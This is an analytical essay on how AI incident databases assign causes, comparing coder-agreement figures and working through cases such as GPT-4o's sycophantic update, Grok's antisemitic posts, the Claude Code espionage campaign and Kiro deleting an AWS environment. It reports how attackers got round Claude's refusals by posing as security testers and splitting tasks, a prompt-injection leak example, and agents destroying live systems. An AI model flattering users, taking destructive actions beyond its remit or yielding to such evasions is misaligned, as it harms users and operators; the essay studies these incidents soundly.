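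Booth's count stops before a large wave of deepfakes that began in late December 2025, when an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users make sexualised images of real women and children, at a rate of 6,700 an hour by one estimate. An editor could enter the episode as one incident or as many, and a coder could blame the users who asked for the images or the company that allowed them. xAI later restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

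A study's subject also determines which causes it can find. Hadan and colleagues selected privacy and ethics incidents, so missing consent was unsurprisingly their leading organisational cause. Jiao and colleagues took 86% of their incidents from the OECD's monitor, which Li and colleagues had rejected. They also studied only incidents involving children, for whom failures to check age or protect young users are especially relevant.

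Exclusion rules can have a similar effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and AI agents, began with 2,249 records from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID. The researchers retrieved 979 of these and kept 695. One of their rules excluded harm that came only from corporate data practices or disputes over training data. That rule makes sense for their question, but it would remove up to 86 of Li and colleagues' incidents, which could raise malicious use from 40% to as much as 48% of the total.

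Most incidents would fall into the same broad group whether coders could record one cause or several. Li and colleagues allowed any number of causes, but the totals for their four stages add up to 540 across 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 41 have modes from more than one stage. In Hadan and colleagues' sample, at most 42 of the 187 incidents with a known cause have causes from more than one group.

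Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident only one cause, which hides important details in individual cases. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a robustness failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, but their totals don't include that deployment failure.

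How categories are grouped can make a much bigger difference. Both Li and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues have a category for breaches of contextual norms. Li and colleagues define it as a system failing to meet users' expectations, for instance by producing gibberish, and put it under development and evaluation. Jiao and colleagues put theirs under deployment and also use it when people apply AI in ways that violate expectations about the care of children. If they had followed Li and colleagues and classed the 398 incidents in this category as technical, technical failures would have risen from 196 to 594 and become the most common cause of harm to children, while deployment failures would have fallen from 779 to 381. Neither grouping is clearly right for a case like My AI, where the chatbot gave the unsuitable answers and Snap chose to offer it to teenagers.

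Researchers also disagree about how to classify "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used one on pictures of their female classmates and shared the results. Jiao and colleagues call this malicious use. Hoffmann treats such apps as harm by design. Hadan and colleagues list programming such software as a developer cause and abusing AI tools as a human cause. The developers of the underlying model may also be involved. When Li and colleagues could identify the nudification tool, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers had not built it for that purpose.

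In Almendralejo, students used the app against their classmates, which is malicious use on any reading of the three causes. But a table that grouped harm by design with other developer faults would move the incident out of the users' column. Many incidents could move the same way. Sexualisation was the main harm to the individual child in 316 of Jiao and colleagues' incidents, more than any other type of harm. They found only 228 cases of malicious use in total, so at least 88 of those 316 must have a different primary cause.

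Deepfakes are also harder to trace than most incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted 962 AIID incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known, and found that those with neither known were mostly deepfakes. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. The AIID editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but rarely identify the tool used to make the scam. Coders can easily assign these incidents to malicious use, because the intent to harm is usually clear, but the incidents are much harder to use as evidence about developers when nobody can check whether the unidentified tool had safeguards or was deliberately built without them.

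### Shares by cause

The table matches each of the three causes to the closest categories in each study. "No count" means the study has no separate total for that cause. The last column includes incidents with other or unclear causes.

| Study | Incidents | Malicious or careless use | Specification failure | Generalization failure | Cannot be assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 | At least 24% | No count | No count | Up to 76% |
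| Li and colleagues | 499 | 40–44% | Up to 5% | No count | 51–60% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | 17–22% | No count | No count | 78–83% |
| Hadan and colleagues | 202 | About 34% | No count | No count | About 66% |
| Velázquez and colleagues | 639 | Malicious use under half | No count | No count | No count |
| AI Incident Tracker, oldest labels | 988 | 29–33% | No count | No count | 67–71% |
| AI Incident Tracker, later labels | About 1,200 | At least 35% | No count | No count | Up to 65% |

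The figures for users are approximate. For Jiao and colleagues, the lower figure covers only malicious use, and the upper figure covers their whole misuse group. For the tracker's oldest labels, the upper figure adds the 40 incidents outside the five largest risk domains, because some may involve overreliance on AI. The 34% for Hadan and colleagues covers their whole human group, including public distrust. Their developer group, which contains some nudification software, could add a few incidents to that share.

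The only figure for specification failures is the 5% from Li and colleagues, which represents 25 incidents with poor training data. That is a high estimate because poor data doesn't always cause a specification failure. It does when it teaches a model the wrong thing, but data that is too narrow to prepare a model for new situations leads to a generalization failure.

The incidents in the last column are mainly of two kinds. In the first, the cause is fairly clear but is not one of the three. A company that collects personal data without consent has done something wrong before its model produces any output, and a school that calls armed police because of an unchecked alert has a deployment problem. These incidents would stay in the last column even with better evidence about the model.

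The other kind is system errors that could be specification or generalization failures. AI failures make up 45% of Hoffmann's sample. The closest categories in the other sources are smaller: 26% in the tracker's oldest labels, 24% for Li and colleagues, 15% for Jiao and colleagues and 12% for Hadan and colleagues. These categories cover different things, and some of the incidents also involve a user, so the percentages can't be added to the users' share.

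The tracker could record some of these incidents more precisely, because one of its subdomains covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. But 253 of the 261 incidents in the system failures domain are labelled "lack of capability or robustness", so at most eight of the 988 incidents can have the label for conflicting goals. Such failures may have been rare in deployed systems, or a model reading news reports may have assigned "lack of capability" whenever a system did something wrong and nobody explained why.

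Developers and deployers seldom explain what caused an incident. Richards and colleagues report that, since the AIID began recording responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received a public response from a company or person allegedly responsible. A bare acknowledgement counts as a response, so even some of those incidents have no account of what went wrong.

Legal proceedings can produce the missing evidence. One AI failure that Hoffmann includes is an algorithm Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault, despite repeated complaints. A lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme.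 This makes a specification failure the most likely of the three causes, because the software was following faulty rules. A coder with only the early complaints would have known that people had lost hours of care, but not why.

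## Where coders disagree and what it does to the totals

Two coders who read only those early complaints about the Arkansas algorithm could easily have named different causes. Several research teams have measured how often coders of AI incidents disagree, and their figures show which kinds of label coders find hard. Their schemes don't have a separate category for each of the three causes, so they haven't measured how often coders disagree about these causes.

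### Published agreement figures

Jiao and colleagues had two coders label 150 randomly chosen incidents involving children before discussing any of them. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, 2025) interviewed people who build software on existing AI models, then sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the problems those developers raised, such as unreliable models and malicious use. Wang, Alam and colleagues (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026) collected incidents involving AI agents, systems in which a language model decides which tools to use and acts on the results. Two language models from different companies labelled the incidents.

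The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two experts to classify ten incidents separately, as a benchmark for its automated tracker. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), by contrast, covers 156 faults in live AI services, which engineers sorted into four technical causes.

| Study | Coders and incidents compared | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people, 150 incidents | Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
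| | | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 |
| | | Plausible worst case | Kappa 0.58 |
| Gao and colleagues | Two people, after two rounds of 50 incidents | Type of failure | Kappa 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two language models, 252 incidents | Adversary | Kappa 0.88 |
| | | Whether the agent's decision caused the harm | Kappa 0.65 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models, three runs | Provider of the system | Kappa 0.86–0.92 |
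| | | Deployer of the system | Kappa 0.66–0.84 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Two people, 10 incidents | Severity of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| | | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Engineers, 31 incidents | Technical root cause | Kappa 0.89 |

Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed more about what had happened to a child than about why. They had the most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulations.

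Gao and colleagues' kappa of 0.71 is for two researchers who had already practised together. They labelled 50 incidents and discussed them, then did the same with another 50, and had reached 0.71 by that point. They labelled the remaining incidents separately in batches of 100, settling disagreements as they went. A newcomer using the same categories might agree with them less often.

The engineers' kappa of 0.89 is much higher, although with only 31 incidents the true value could be as low as 0.75. Their four categories were failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. None of these depends on what a user intended or what a developer should have rewarded.

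Wang and colleagues' two models agreed well on each of six questions, but they differed on at least one in 134 incidents, more than half the total. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled the disagreements. In a later check, GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm without seeing the final labels. It matched those labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in only 55. Kappa was nevertheless slightly lower for the attacker (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70), because 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker, which made chance agreement on that question high. For counting causes, the more useful figure is the 17 root causes, almost a quarter of the 72, that came out differently. That figure may be too low, because GPT-5.6-luna had helped to settle the original labels.

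One of the researchers also read 30 incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root cause labels in every one. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 5% of incidents were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in five.

### The claim that a model matches human experts

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the tracker agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. In the June 2026 pilot, every model tested scored above the human baseline on the causal taxonomy. The project measured agreement on these labels as the percentage of matches, without correcting for chance.

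This comparison favours the models. The project compared each model with the consensus labels the two experts reached after discussing their differences, but the human baseline is how often the experts agreed before that discussion. Suppose each expert gets 80% of yes-or-no labels right and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68% of labels, because they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If the consensus is correct, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match it on 80% of labels, which is 12 points above the baseline even though the model is no more accurate than either expert.

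The sample also had only ten incidents, so for the taxonomies with one label per incident, changing a single label moves the score by ten percentage points. The project improved its instructions for the EU risk levels using the same ten incidents on which it then reported success. It plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check future versions.

In an earlier check, Mylius compared some of the tracker's severity ratings with a human's and estimated that they differed by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A few differed by much more, and Mylius traced some of these gaps to sparse or inconsistent news reports. The 20% figure can't be applied to the cause labels, which the model assigns separately.

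A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the MIT project ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tracker switches models, part of any change in its totals could therefore be noise.

Some coding teams have described their disagreements without quantifying them. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators using CSET's harm taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. Li and colleagues relied on discussion, which can correct an oversight, but when the record doesn't contain the answer, the label the coders agree on is still a guess. Unless coders measure agreement before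 the discussion, readers can't tell how many of the labels in the totals began as differing guesses.

### Missing facts

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. A company may know how it configured a model but not publish it, which makes the fact unavailable to a coder. If logs were never kept or were destroyed, nobody can recover what the system did, and that fact is unattainable. The editors therefore expect gaps even if the law requires reporting. They see the same problem with causation, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently.

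*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to analyze an incident involving an AI agent: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases seldom contain these. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

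When facts are missing, coders fill the gaps from their own experience, and two experienced people may fill them differently. An "unclear" option helps if coders are equally willing to use it. Otherwise a cautious coder and a confident one will code incidents differently even when they understand them the same way.

Wrong facts are more dangerous than missing ones because they can lead coders to agree on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that the sources contradicted. One was a widely reported story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so two coders who had read only the headline would have agreed on the wrong cause.

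### Several causes at once

Coders can also agree on every fact and still choose different labels. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger after reading malicious instructions hidden on a web page. The developer had not filtered the agent's inputs well enough, and somebody had put the instructions there. Both are true, and more evidence would not change that. If the scheme allows only one cause, the coders have to decide which matters more.

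Coders disagree more when an incident is long or combines several events. Paeth and colleagues point out that an incident lasting several years may involve several versions of a system, each with its own faults. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Two coders who each pick one cause for such an entry may be thinking of different crashes.

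The obvious remedy is to let coders record several causes, as Gao and colleagues did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested going further by having the model score every category's relevance to each incident. Either approach removes the need to choose a single cause, though coders can still disagree about whether to include a minor factor.

Ezell and colleagues accept overlapping categories because they want to prevent future incidents. They say a badly specified reward can count as a fault in the system or in how someone defined the task, and they advise analysts to use whichever category points to a useful fix. This is sensible advice for investigators, but it makes causes harder to count because an engineer and a product manager may put the same fault in different categories.

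### Intent and the stopping point

Improper and malicious use differ in what the user intended, but an incident report usually records only what the user did. A teenager who posts an AI-altered picture of a classmate may have wanted to humiliate her or may have thought it was a harmless joke, and the picture is the same either way. Coders can follow a written definition that presumes one motive or the other, but they still won't know which is true.

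This seems to conflict with the kappa of 0.88 for adversaries, the highest among Wang and colleagues' labels, but coders are probably good at recognising organised attacks and much worse at judging the motives of ordinary users. Many of the incidents in that study were attacks that researchers had staged on commercial products to demonstrate a weakness, so nobody had to infer that there was an attacker. Hidden instructions on a web page also reveal their author's purpose, which a careless or cruel request to a chatbot may not.

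Coders also need to know how far back to trace the events. Wang and colleagues record the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database after an unclear request, they would record "wrong target" and not count the unclear request. A coder who traced the events further back might blame the person who wrote the request or the company that gave the agent access to live data.

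A stopping rule makes coders more consistent by making them all leave out the same things. In an extreme case, coders who always had to blame the last person to act would agree nearly perfectly and attribute most incidents to users. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a distribution of causes is accurate if the coding rule largely determined it.

### How aviation and medicine code accidents

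Accident researchers in other fields have tried to avoid the stopping problem by coding several levels of cause. The best-known scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), comes from aviation and has 18 categories on four levels. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* explains that analysts start with the errors of the people directly involved and work up to the conditions behind them: preconditions such as a poor working environment, then unsafe supervision, and finally the influence of the organisation.

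Researchers have since applied HFACS to hospitals, railways, shipping and the oil industry. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* uses it for medication errors. If a tired nurse gives a patient the wrong dose on an understaffed ward, an analyst can record the nurse's mistake, the tiredness and the staffing decision. Someone coding AI incidents by proximate cause would record only the mistake.

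Studies of whether HFACS analysts agree have had mixed results. In 2010, Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested an Australian Defence Force version on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement on both detailed descriptions and broader categories. A 2015 review by Tara Cohen and the developers of HFACS, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, concluded that most studies of its reliability found acceptable agreement.

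Aviation accident investigators can often use recordings and interviews, which people coding AI incidents from news reports rarely have. With HFACS, they can also record causes at several levels instead of choosing one. If analysts with these advantages sometimes disagree, better evidence and a layered scheme would probably improve the coding of AI incidents but not make it reliable in every case.

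### From wrong labels to wrong totals

Disagreement over the two distinctions that Jiao and colleagues' coders found hardest would have little effect on the shares of the broad groups. Improper use and malicious use both belong to the misuse group, and violations of contextual norms and breaches of regulations both belong to the deployment group. Confusing improper use with malicious use would, however, make it harder to separate careless users from malicious ones.

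Confusion between specification and generalization failures is more damaging because those are two of the causes being counted. An invented example shows how much. Suppose every incident has one of three true causes, and coders label them with these error rates:

| True cause | Labelled malicious use | Labelled specification | Labelled generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 90% | 5% | 5% |
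| Specification failure | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Generalization failure | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The coders are good at recognising malicious use and only a little better than a coin toss at separating the other two. If malicious use really causes 40% of incidents and the other causes 30% each, the recorded share of specification failures is

0.05 × 40 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 30 = 32%

The same calculation for each cause, and for a second world in which generalization failures are five times as common as specification failures, gives these totals:

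| | Malicious use | Specification | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world, true shares | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| First world, recorded shares | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Second world, true shares | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Second world, recorded shares | 42% | 28% | 30% |

The recorded share for malicious use is nearly right in both worlds. Coders miss 4 points of real malicious use and wrongly add 6 points from the other causes, so most of the error cancels out. The recorded share also rises with the true share. Coders would record 26% if malicious use were really 20% of incidents, and 58% if it were 60%.

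The split between the other two causes almost disappears from the recorded totals. Specification failures fall from 30% of incidents in the first world to 10% in the second, but their recorded share falls by only 4 points. A reader of the second set of totals would think the two causes were about equally common.

If malicious use stays at 40%, the true share of specification failures could be anywhere from zero to 60%, but these coders would always record between 26% and 38%. In a random sample of 200 incidents, the size of Hoffmann's, a recorded share of 32% has a margin of sampling error of about 6 points. That covers the whole range the coders could record, so we could learn almost nothing about the split from the sample.

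Anyone who knew the coders' error rates could calculate the true shares from the recorded ones. But a one-point change in the true share changes the recorded share by only a fifth of a point, so the correction multiplies any sampling error by five. Even with 1,000 incidents, the corrected estimate would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. The error rates would also have to come from incidents whose causes investigators had established, and coders may make different mistakes on uninvestigated incidents.

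Coders can have this problem and still reach a respectable kappa. If two coders had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, their kappa across the three causes would be about 0.37 in the first world. Merging specification and generalization failures into one category for system errors would raise it to about 0.63. Several published figures are close to this, and they come from schemes that don't require coders to make the harder distinction between those two causes.

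## Disputed cases, worked through

If coders disagree largely because they lack facts, labels should improve once someone with inside knowledge explains what happened. Six well-known incidents show how far that is true. The test consists of three questions. Would a careful, well-meaning user have avoided the harm? Did the objective, training signal or instructions favour the behaviour? If not, was the situation unlike those in training and testing?

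### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon shared screenshots of fawning replies, some from conversations that did not call for agreement. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A coder with only the screenshots could have ruled out the users as the cause, but could not have known whether training had rewarded flattery or whether the model had behaved well in testing and then changed after release.

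OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had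 been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards it, although neither signal has changed.

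On this account, the answer to the second question is "yes". OpenAI had stated the right goal, since its written guide to model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But it trained the model on the reward signals, which favoured the wrong behaviour. The answer to the third question is probably "no", because there were signs of the problem before launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because it had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

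The label is therefore probably specification failure, but this is not proven. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made the problem worse in some cases. It also did not report retraining the update without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Several explanations circulated within two days. In its first statement, xAI mentioned updating the model (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). The computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected xAI had quietly begun to release its next model, Grok 4, and thought a fix would probably require retraining, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's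 xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

The incident's label depends on whether a new model, a manipulative user or a bad instruction caused it. A few days later, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces much of the statement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that one of the instructions told Grok it was "not afraid to offend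 people who are politically correct". xAI added that the update had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

If Musk is right, users provoked some of the posts. But if Grok also picked up views from earlier posts in a thread, a well-meaning person who asked it an ordinary question in a thread with extremist posts could have received an extremist answer. In that case, provocation contributed to some of the posts but can't explain the whole episode.

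The instructions are a better candidate for the cause. A system that follows a bad instruction has a specification failure, whether someone gave the instruction deliberately or by accident. One could also call the incident a software bug, since nobody at xAI meant Grok to have those instructions that night, but the bug did its damage by changing what Grok was told to do.

xAI's claim that the model had nothing to do with the incident is plausible as an account of what changed on 7 July, but much less convincing as an explanation of why the posts were so extreme. xAI quoted no instruction to praise Hitler, and another model with the same instructions might only have been rude. The step from "willing to offend" to antisemitism depends on what Grok had learned in training, so there may have been a generalization failure as well as a specification failure. Outsiders could check this only by giving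 several models the old instructions and the same threads.

xAI's account also matters for the remedy. Czopek had pointed to an instruction that xAI had published deliberately, whereas xAI blamed one that came back by mistake. Both give the label "specification failure". But a mistake in the code calls for better checks on code, and xAI duly removed the old code and reworked the system. A deliberate instruction to be politically incorrect would call for a different decision by the people in charge.

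### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In the third case, there were no earlier reports to correct. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Fortune (2025) based its coverage on Anthropic's post. The AI Incident Database has since collected 34 reports about the campaign, according to its *AI agent systems* page. The number of reports is little indication of how well supported the story is, because the reporters didn't have Anthropic's records of what Claude did.

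Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that attacked roughly 30 targets and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude's training should have made it refuse. The group got round this by posing as employees of security firms testing defences, and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

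This incident is clearly malicious use, because a well-meaning user would not break into government agencies. The AI Incident Database lists the attackers as deployers and Anthropic as the developer.

The failed refusals are harder to classify, and there are three ways to read them:

- Anthropic wants Claude to help people who test defences, and Claude helped people who said that they were doing so. If training rewarded taking such statements on trust, this is a specification failure.
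- Anthropic trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. If that training worked on open requests and broke down when the operators used a false identity and small tasks, this is a generalization failure.
- If every task really did look legitimate by itself, Claude may have made no mistake that it had the information to avoid. The fault would then lie in the monitoring of accounts, which is a deployment failure.

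Anthropic's response fits the last reading best. The company banned the accounts, improved the classifiers that look for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. But that reading is hard to accept for the whole campaign, because Claude also tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which a defensive test would not normally require. Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the results of earlier refusal tests, so nobody outside the company can choose between the first two readings. The best available label is malicious use, with a second cause still unassigned.

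Another model failure, hallucination, should not count as a cause. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. A coder who lists every recorded fault as a cause would include hallucination, although it reduced the harm in this incident.

### Invented citations in court

Li and colleagues give invented citations two labels, hallucination and improper use. *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, shows what an official inquiry can add to those labels. In 2023 lawyers for a plaintiff suing the airline Avianca in New York cited several court decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce them. They filed text that ChatGPT had made up, and one of them, Steven Schwartz, later admitted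 that the cases had come from ChatGPT. Wide press coverage began with that admission, so even early readers knew that both a chatbot and a lawyer were involved.

Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had even asked it whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. That was a check of sorts, so the first question is not trivial. Still, ordinary care for a lawyer means looking up a decision in a legal database before citing it, and doing so would have avoided the harm. Castel largely agreed, ruling in June 2023 that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, finding bad faith partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

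The ruling establishes the user's part in the incident more firmly than any news report could. The filing was careless, and what followed was worse than careless. The ruling doesn't settle why ChatGPT invented the cases, because OpenAI was not a party and the judge was deciding whether to punish lawyers. The second and third questions therefore stay open. The Arkansas home care lawsuit, by contrast, was about an algorithm's decisions, and it exposed faults in the software. Lawsuits tend to produce evidence about whatever conduct or decisions are in dispute. If most court cases about invented citations are about lawyers' conduct, they will keep producing evidence of careless use and very little about why the software invents citations.

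So the incident keeps both labels, and no court finding in this case helps show whether the "hallucination" was a specification failure or a generalization failure.

### The AWS outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The newspaper had four sources, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Engineers had let Kiro handle a problem without intervening, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The interruption lasted about 13 hours in mid-December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China.

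Amazon rejected this the next day. It wrote that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (somebody had set the permissions wrongly), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also told the press that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon denied outright the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

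The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Amazon's public reply did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It explained why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources described who or what decided on it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and so would a less drastic fix by Kiro. Saying that any tool *could* have deleted the environment is not enough to show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same permissions and the same problem would have been just as likely to delete everything.

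"User error" is also an odd description of what Amazon disclosed. The user was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon tool on an Amazon service, so the user, developer and deployer all belonged to one company. Whether the engineer was careless depends on what the company's rules required. According to The Decoder, Amazon's tools had the permissions of a human operator, and peer review of their changes was not mandatory. Amazon confirmed that it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If no rule required peer review in December, the lapse was mainly the organisation's, and the label is deployment failure. If the engineer set up the role incorrectly and against instructions, careless use would be a fair label too.

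The decision to delete remains unexplained. Kiro may have done what the engineer's request literally asked for, which would be a specification failure. Or it may have treated a live service like a test system, where the same repair is harmless, which would be a generalization failure. Amazon has published neither the request nor Kiro's logs.

Three records of the incident differ on its cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026), the Spanish-language page for the entry, gives both accounts without choosing between them. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), produced by an automated monitor, mentions Amazon's explanation but attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7105* (2026) preserves a headline from The Verge that accuses Amazon of blaming its employees for the agent's mistake. Someone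 counting causes from these records would count the first as disputed, the second as a system failure, and the third as something close to a system failure that Amazon tried to excuse.

### The deleted television season

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had erased the whole edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished material. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that stage and said it knew nothing about an AI.

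TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the loss of the season, with no AI involved, and its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, added that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

The original story persisted after the correction. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blames the agent in its headline and opening sentence, and gives TV4's finding of a "human factor" further down. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, puts TV4's explanation directly under the headline but then tells the AI version as fact. Prada begins with an earlier incident in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had wiped a company's data.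 The similarity between the two stories probably made the Swedish one much more believable. An agent from the coding company Replit also destroyed a production database in 2025, and people now seem to accept new reports of this kind without much proof.

If TV4 is right, the season would have been lost in the same way without an AI system. The event then fails the but-for test, so the three questions do not apply and it does not belong in an AI incident database. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, the most likely label is deployment failure, because somebody gave an agent the power to delete finished work that had no usable backup. TV4's account is better supported because it rests on an investigation rather than unnamed sources. However, TV4 attributes the loss to "human error" without saying who deleted the files or how, and it has not published the evidence. For preventing such a loss,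 the failed backup matters more than which account is right.

### What disclosure changed

The table compares the main label a coder could reasonably have given just before the explanation with the label that fits afterward. "System error" means the system seemed to be at fault, but the coder could not tell whether it was a specification failure or a generalization failure.

| Incident | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Still open |
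|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | System error | Specification failure | How much each change contributed |
| Grok's posts | Specification failure | Specification failure | Whether generalization also failed |
| Claude Code espionage | No earlier report | Malicious use | Why the refusals failed |
| Invented citations | Careless use and system error | Careless use and system error | Why the model invented cases |
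| AWS outage | System error | Deployment failure | Why the agent chose deletion |
| Swedish television season | System error | Not an AI incident | Who made the error |

Disclosure changed the main label in three of the six cases. It shifted the cause towards the developer's training signal in one, and from the AI system towards people or organisations in the other two. The AWS change is the least certain, because a coder who focused on the missing oversight in the first reports could have chosen deployment failure from the start. Grok's label stayed the same only because Czopek had already read the public instructions.

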